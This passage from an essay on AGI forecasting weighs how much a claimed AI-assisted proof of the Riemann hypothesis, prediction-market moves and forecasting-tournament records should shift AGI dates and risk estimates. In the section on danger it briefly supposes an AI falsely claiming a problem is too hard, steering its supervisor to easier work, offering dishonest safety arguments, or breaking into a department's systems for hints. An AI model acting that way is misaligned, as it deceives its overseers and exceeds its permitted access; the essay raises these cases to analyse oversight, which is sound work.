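An AGI would have to do this kind of work without Alpöge, so how much he contributed matters to the forecast. According to the *Transformation* column, the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge spent months going back and forth with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, a contrast that Quanta's reporter drew and Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, described the collaboration as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse."

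Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, and it failed. It succeeded in November, with an expert choosing the direction. The model may have improved in between, so we can't tell how much the expert helped.

The guidance makes the proof weaker evidence about AI that works alone. It weakens Häggström's argument much less, because Anthropic has plenty of experts who can guide Claude through AI research and who will work with it to build the next version.

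Claude also did a great deal by itself. Snider says that Alpöge could leave it unsupervised for weeks at a time, and he doubts that Alpöge would have noticed anything wrong if Claude had said the problem was too hard for it, or persuaded him to switch to an easier one. The company's other models may be less persistent, but most definitions of AGI require the ability to keep working on a task for weeks, which short tests can't show.

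### If a person could have done it

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on his own proof for over a decade without AI. The news forced Masullo to release the draft early, and by his own account it is far from ready. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

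If experts manage to repair the human proof, we would know that one person could prove the Riemann hypothesis in about ten years, in under a thousand pages. The claim on X that the problem was easier than we expected would look more plausible, and the AI proof would look less like something beyond human reach.

But this would hardly change the forecast. Say Masullo's success persuaded our forecaster that the full nine years of surprise came from an easy theorem and none from faster progress. Her AGI date would then come forward by nine years times the correlation between the two difficulties:

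| Correlation | Shift before she hears of Masullo | Shift if the theorem was simply easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 years | none |
| 0.3 | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.8 | 7.4 years | 7.2 years |

Only someone who sees no connection between the theorem and AGI would leave the forecast unchanged. Even this table probably gives the draft too much weight, because it measures difficulty for AI by difficulty for people. Masullo needed over ten years, while the steps in Alpöge's timeline took six weeks.

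If the draft can't be fixed, she learns very little. Maier notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong.

### How many months or years?

Assuming a nine-year surprise, we estimated earlier that the forecast should shift by 4.3 years if AGI depends mainly on better algorithms and 3.1 years if it also requires a capable robot. With a five-year surprise, those shifts shrink to roughly 2.4 and 1.7 years.

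Those figures are still based on the assumption that the proof was fresh news. A forecaster who had followed the autumn's results, and had taken METR's report into account as Lifland and colleagues did ten days before the proof, had already moved her forecast much of the way. A further move of a few months to a year seems reasonable for her, and a larger one if the proof turns out to contain a deep new idea. A forecaster who had not changed her AGI date since the spring should move it by years, but should attribute most of that change to the results of September and October.

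AGI forecasts from just before and just after the proof are hard to find, so we can't easily compare this with what forecasters did. Aaronson mentions that, a couple of days before the proof, many of the smartest people he knew already expected self-improving AI and the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. They had little room to shorten their forecasts further. Häggström wrote "within months" after the proof, but he links it to an earlier post in which he had already called timelines "crazy short", so it's unclear how much the proof changed his forecast.

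### The odds on P versus NP

Forecasters left one numerical record, though it concerns mathematics rather than AGI. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It is probably the most famous open problem left now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the probability of an answer before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50% in a week on a real-money prediction market.

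Going from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19. If the Riemann proof was the only new evidence, it would have to be 19 times as probable if somebody soon settles P versus NP as if nobody does. Suppose traders had given a Riemann proof that month a 4% chance if P versus NP was going to stay open. They would have needed to give it a 76% chance if P versus NP was soon to be settled, and it's hard to see why they would. Other mathematical news that week may have moved the price too, but it would have to be very strong evidence.

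Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction and adds that the market should have been above 5% before it. If the market had started at 15%, a likelihood ratio of less than 6 would have been enough to bring it to the same level. Part of the jump therefore corrected an earlier underestimate, which looks the same on a chart as a response to new evidence.

He also thought 16% was too high for a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low and made no sense. The prices for 2026 and 2027 don't fit together very well either. If the chance stayed at 16% for every 37 days, the chance of an answer by the end of 2027 would be about 85%. A 2027 price nearer 50% makes sense if traders thought an answer was especially likely in the next few weeks, perhaps because they suspected, understandably after the Riemann proof, that a company already had one.

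### Does a shorter timeline mean more danger?

Many people who brought their AGI dates forward after the proof also became more afraid of AI. Snider accepts the shorter timelines and rejects the extra fear. Suppose our forecaster thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely if AGI arrives before 2030, when people have had little time to prepare, and 10% likely if it arrives later. With a 30% chance of early arrival, her overall risk is:

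0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%

If the proof raises the chance of early arrival to 45%, her overall risk rises to 14.5%. But if it also persuades her to lower her estimate of the danger of early AGI from 20% to 15%, her overall risk falls to about 12%. Snider's argument is about how dangerous early AGI would be.

Snider has two reasons for lowering it. First, he thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it had broad freedom to act, because people might use such an AI to work out how to make later ones safe. The usual objection to that plan is that any AI clever enough to help would be too dangerous to trust. Second, Claude was clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis and, as far as anyone knows, spent weeks doing what Alpöge had asked. An AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network that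 researchers are trying to interpret.

A commenter called Random Developer replied that it depends on whether lasting control over a much smarter AI is possible. If it is impossible, or far harder than the hardest problems in mathematics, then an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis will speed up the development of dangerous systems long before it makes them safe.

Snider's example also depends on Lean more than he acknowledges. Alpöge could leave Claude to work alone without having to trust it, because Lean would reject any false step. Safety research has no such program. If an AI submitted a mistaken or dishonest argument that a new model is safe, people would have to find the flaw themselves. Snider is confident that Claude wouldn't have got away with breaking into Harvard's mathematics department for hints, mainly because of the security measures that followed the attack on Hugging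 Face and only partly because of Claude's good character.

So the proof is decent evidence that AI can do very hard research when a computer checks the answer, but weak evidence that it would behave as well without the check. A forecaster could reasonably lower the 20% to, say, 18%. With a 45% chance of early arrival, her overall risk would then be 13.6%, slightly higher than before the proof.

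## Have forecasters moved too much or too little?

Traders raised the chance of an early answer to P versus NP from 5% to more than 50% in a week, which looked like an overreaction. About half of a sound forecaster's 50% forecasts come true, so a forecast that starts at 5% should reach 50% at most one time in ten. This may have been one of those times, and we can't tell from a single price. To judge whether forecasters move too far or not far enough, we need many forecasts that people wrote down beforehand.

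### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

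Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
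| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so it's fairer to count one large mistake than four separate ones, and the experts made a smaller version of the same mistake.

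The superforecasters and the experts did not underestimate technology in general. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. This gives some support to forecasting from trends, though many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

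### Does a good record in the short run help with distant dates?

The correlations between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100, were all close to zero. The organizers had hoped this accuracy would show whom to trust on long-term questions, but it did not.

One reason may be that the participants were so similar in skill that their scores were hard to tell apart. A deeper reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. An analysis by Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If both expect the same score, its likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so getting that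 score supports neither view over the other.

Suppose our forecaster learns that Ann, who expects AGI in 2030, had a better forecasting record last year than Ben, who expects it in 2060. This gives the forecaster a reason to move towards Ann's date only if people who expect AGI early are generally more likely to have good records than people who expect it late.

That finding is about people's scores and doesn't settle how much the results themselves should move a forecast. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. Someone who based both that 1% and the 2.3% for Olympiad gold on the same expectation of slow progress should now doubt both forecasts.

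### Forecasts for 2025

A second set of forecasts turned out much better. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 people replied. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they expected much faster progress than the tournament's superforecasters did.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
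|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

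Forecasters' largest error on AI's progress was about revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have been too low even from the correct figure. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

These forecasters did better than the 2022 group partly because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. They were also different people, so we can't conclude that anyone had learned from the earlier mistakes. Within the survey, respondents with AGI dates after 2030 scored slightly better than those with earlier dates, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

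*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, made bolder forecasts, and progress overall was slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. On the software-fault benchmark, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace at about 0.65, and in July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 0.75.

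In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, after 33 months. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 0.75 times that pace, they would arrive in August 2027 and December 2028.

The pace, however, depends a good deal on how one pools the predictions. The February figure is an average over categories, while a plain average of the individual predictions was already 0.75. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power to grow more slowly later, which at the February pace would delay both dates by several months to a year.

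Forecasters who expected very fast progress were too early, and those who expected slow progress were much too late. We can't tell from this whether either group changed its mind by the right amount when the evidence came in.

### Dates that keep sliding

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander checked their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and found that six were too early and six were too late.

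Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different scientists. Nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the scientists had expected them to take four to ten years. AI had already reached some milestones on the list before the survey. For example, a program beat poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 group didn't expect AI to be that good until 2027.

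For a typical milestone, the second group's date was three years later than the first group's, although six years had passed. Alexander suspects that many experts say an event is some sensible-sounding number of years away, and give the same number whatever year it is. The writer Charles Platt had similarly noticed that human-level AI always seemed to be thirty years away.

A forecaster can be right to keep moving her date back. If something has a 2.3% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median is always about thirty years away, so she should move it back by a year every year. The problem in 2022 was that language models had become far more capable since 2016, but the scientists' estimates of the years remaining had hardly changed.

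Forecasters did change their minds about mathematics. The first group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the second expected it in 2037. AI did this by 2026 at the latest, with the Riemann proof. The second forecast was 29 years earlier than the first, but still at least 11 years too late.

### Which drifts are suspicious?

As the example of the ten shops showed, a forecaster shouldn't expect news to change her probability on average, but she can often predict which way it will probably go. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within the next four years, with an 8.5% chance each year if it hasn't arrived by then. If AGI doesn't arrive and there is no other news, her probability for that deadline will fall each year, from 30% to 23%, 16%, 9% and finally zero. She can predict that a fall is likely every year without making an error, because the small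 chance of a jump to 100% balances it.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes the opposite case, in which a politician will win the election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so it is sensible for an observer to keep nudging her forecast upwards.

Repeatedly moving an AGI forecast earlier is harder to justify than repeatedly moving it later. Time passing without AGI pushes the date later, so a forecaster who keeps moving hers earlier must keep getting news that is stronger than she expected. That can happen two or three times by luck. But if she can already tell that next year's news will probably move the date earlier, and by more than disappointing news would move it later, she should move it earlier now.

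### Longer in 2025, shorter in 2026

In August 2025, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought it quite possible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, and it hadn't. Because he had given real weight to such a jump, he was right to lower his probabilities when it didn't happen.

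A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one disappointing model, GPT-5. Greenblatt replied that most of the change in his forecast came from the rest of the year's evidence, and that the release had only prompted him to write it up.

Over 2025 he moved his median about two years later, from roughly January 2032 to January 2034. He said he had partly inferred the starting figure from an online comment, and in August he had given a date one year later, the start of 2033, for the same point in time. Because the starting figure is uncertain by a year, it's hard to judge whether the revision was the right size.

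In August 2025 he also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. By November 2026 they had reached a working week and were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach two weeks in about March 2027. He had lengthened his timeline shortly before progress sped up, though that may still have been the right response to what he knew at the time.

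Public opinion swung much more sharply. According to 80,000 Hours, short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, then lost popularity during 2025. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote of a "powerful alien tool" that was transforming his profession. Wiblin had just finished a video about why timelines were getting longer, and he now thinks it may be the worst-timed work he has published.

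Wiblin points out that progress on the Epoch index sped up in September 2024 and continued at the faster rate through the gloomy months and the excited ones that followed. That suggests people overreacted in both directions.

A more charitable explanation starts from Wiblin's view that agents became useful because they made fewer mistakes at each step of a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that goes wrong on 2% of steps finishes the job 13% of the time. If its error rate halves, it finishes 37% of the time, and if the rate halves again, 61%. The improvement is steady, but someone who tries the agent only at the start and the end will see it go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Karpathy therefore had good reason to change his mind about whether agents were worth using, but a forecaster who had been tracking the error rate would have had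 less reason to revise the date of AGI.

In a March 2026 statement that Wiblin reads out, Paul Christiano judged that progress had been at around the 90th percentile of what he expected in 2021. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress at least that fast about one time in ten. Christiano added that he no longer had strong numerical indicators that transformative AI was far off, and that people were "flying blind".

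### A panel that hardly moved

While commentators were reversing their positions, the members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, barely changed their forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that they estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They used a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

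The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised their answer by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. This is only indirect evidence about AGI dates, since someone could move their AGI forecast five years earlier and still expect about the same effect by 2040.

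The panel's forecasts of time horizons are easier to check. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. About four-fifths of the growth the panel expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

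The experts' longer forecast is stranger. They expected the 80% horizon to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months, the old long-run rate. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach eight hours in about September 2027. But the median date for eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, and some experts may have expected progress to slow down. Even so, the experts seem to have followed the trend for the first eight months and largely abandoned it after that.

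The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. The definition requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. We can't yet check the 2050 forecast. The forecasters whose short-run predictions we can check have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. That is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but the tournament showed that errors on near-term questions are weak evidence about long-term ones.

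### Movement and uncertainty

It would help to have a test of overreaction that doesn't depend on knowing what the right forecast was. Augenblick and Rabin found one. For a yes-or-no question, they measure a forecaster's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her probability. It is greatest at 50% and falls to zero when she knows the answer. They measure her movement by squaring each change in p and adding the squares. If she updates correctly, then on average:

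sum of (changes in p)² = fall in p(1 − p)

In other words, someone who changes her mind a lot should be learning a lot, and should end up more certain.

If she moves her probability from p to q, her movement minus her fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q must equal p on average, this difference is zero on average.

Say our forecaster's probability of AGI before 2030 goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, and up to 60% again. Each change contributes 0.3², or 0.09, so her movement is 0.27. Her initial uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is also how much movement she should have expected, on average, between her first forecast and the day she learns the answer. She has already exceeded that amount, and her uncertainty has risen to 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

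This isn't enough to show that she was irrational. If a perfectly rational forecaster starts at 30% and hears nothing for years, there is a 30% chance that AGI then arrives and the forecast jumps 70 points at once, a movement of 0.49. Augenblick and Rabin's formula for a single question guarantees only that, from a start of 30%, total movement exceeds about 2.5 no more than 5% of the time. She would need about 27 swings of thirty points to reach that limit. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true limit is lower, perhaps half that, but one person's forecast of one event will rarely show whether that person is rational.

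The test is much stronger with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, updating as often as they liked. On average, the volunteers moved their forecasts 20% more than they should have for the amount they learned. The same people tended to do this repeatedly. Among those who forecast most often, the correlation between excess movement in the first half of a year and in the second was 0.71. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, and most of that excess disappeared when the researchers ignored very small bets.

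Nobody seems to have run this test on a large set of AGI forecasts. It requires repeated probabilities for a fixed deadline, and most forecasters publish a median date instead. Greenblatt is an exception. When he cut his probability from 25% to 15%, the movement was 0.01 and uncertainty fell by 0.06, which shows no sign of overreaction. His other revision can't be used to check for overreaction or underreaction, because movement always equals the fall in uncertainty when a revision starts from 50%.

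Dates are harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that however much a series of expected dates jumps around, we can't tell whether it moved too much to be rational unless we also know how wide a range of dates the forecast covered. Alexander, for instance, thinks Metaculus forecasters overreacted to GPT-3, and their dates do look as if they overreacted, recovered, and then overreacted again: their date for an easier version of general AI began at 2055, fell to 2033, gradually rose by about fifteen years for no clear reason, and in 2022 dropped below its previous low.

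For dates, a version of the test compares the sum of the squared changes with the fall in the forecast's variance. Here the sum is 22² + 15² + 15², or 934, and slightly more with the lower final date. A forecaster who began with a standard deviation of a little over 30 years should expect about that much movement by the time she is nearly sure of the date. This calculation treats Metaculus's central dates as averages, which is only roughly right. That much uncertainty was reasonable in 2020, when the forecasters thought even this easier form of AGI was 35 years off. So the swings may have been about the right size, although the slow climb in the middle still needs explaining.

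### Weak news and strong news

Some of the disagreement about whether people overreact to news may come from treating all news alike. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested whether the answer depends on how informative the news is. They told 500 people that two possibilities were equally likely, showed them a clue of known reliability and asked for a new probability. The clues came in 16 strengths. Earlier experimenters had almost always used fairly strong clues and concluded that people underreact.

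With strong clues, these people underreacted too. With weak ones they overreacted, and treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. If we measure strength as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, their behavior fits this formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Here is what it implies for somebody who starts at 50%:

| True likelihood ratio | She treats it as | She should move to | She moves to |
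|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

The errors in the first row look small, but they can compound. Twenty independent pieces of news, each with a ratio of 1.1, should multiply the odds by 6.7. If our forecaster updates on each piece as it arrives and makes the same error every time, she will multiply the odds by 19. She would do better to save up the news and judge it together, but she would still make errors, because the same experimenters found that people who see several clues at once give too little weight to how many there are.

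People who did well on a test of careful reasoning, or who had more practice at the task, made smaller errors in both directions. But Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern where real money was at stake, in more than five million sports bets and in the prices of options on the US stock market. When an option had months to run, the day's news was weak evidence of where the market would finish, and prices moved too much. In the last two weeks, when each day's news mattered a great deal, prices moved too little or about the right amount.

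For a forecaster who thinks AGI is decades away, most AI news is weak evidence, like news about an option with months to run. A new model that scores a few points above the last one might have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and we expect her to overreact to it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled was much stronger evidence, and she may underreact to it, moving from 50% to 88% when she should have moved to 95%. Nobody has tested whether AGI forecasters behave like the people in the experiment, who knew how reliable each clue was. A forecaster has to estimate the reliability of AI news herself, and she could easily make a larger error in that estimate than in how she updates on it.
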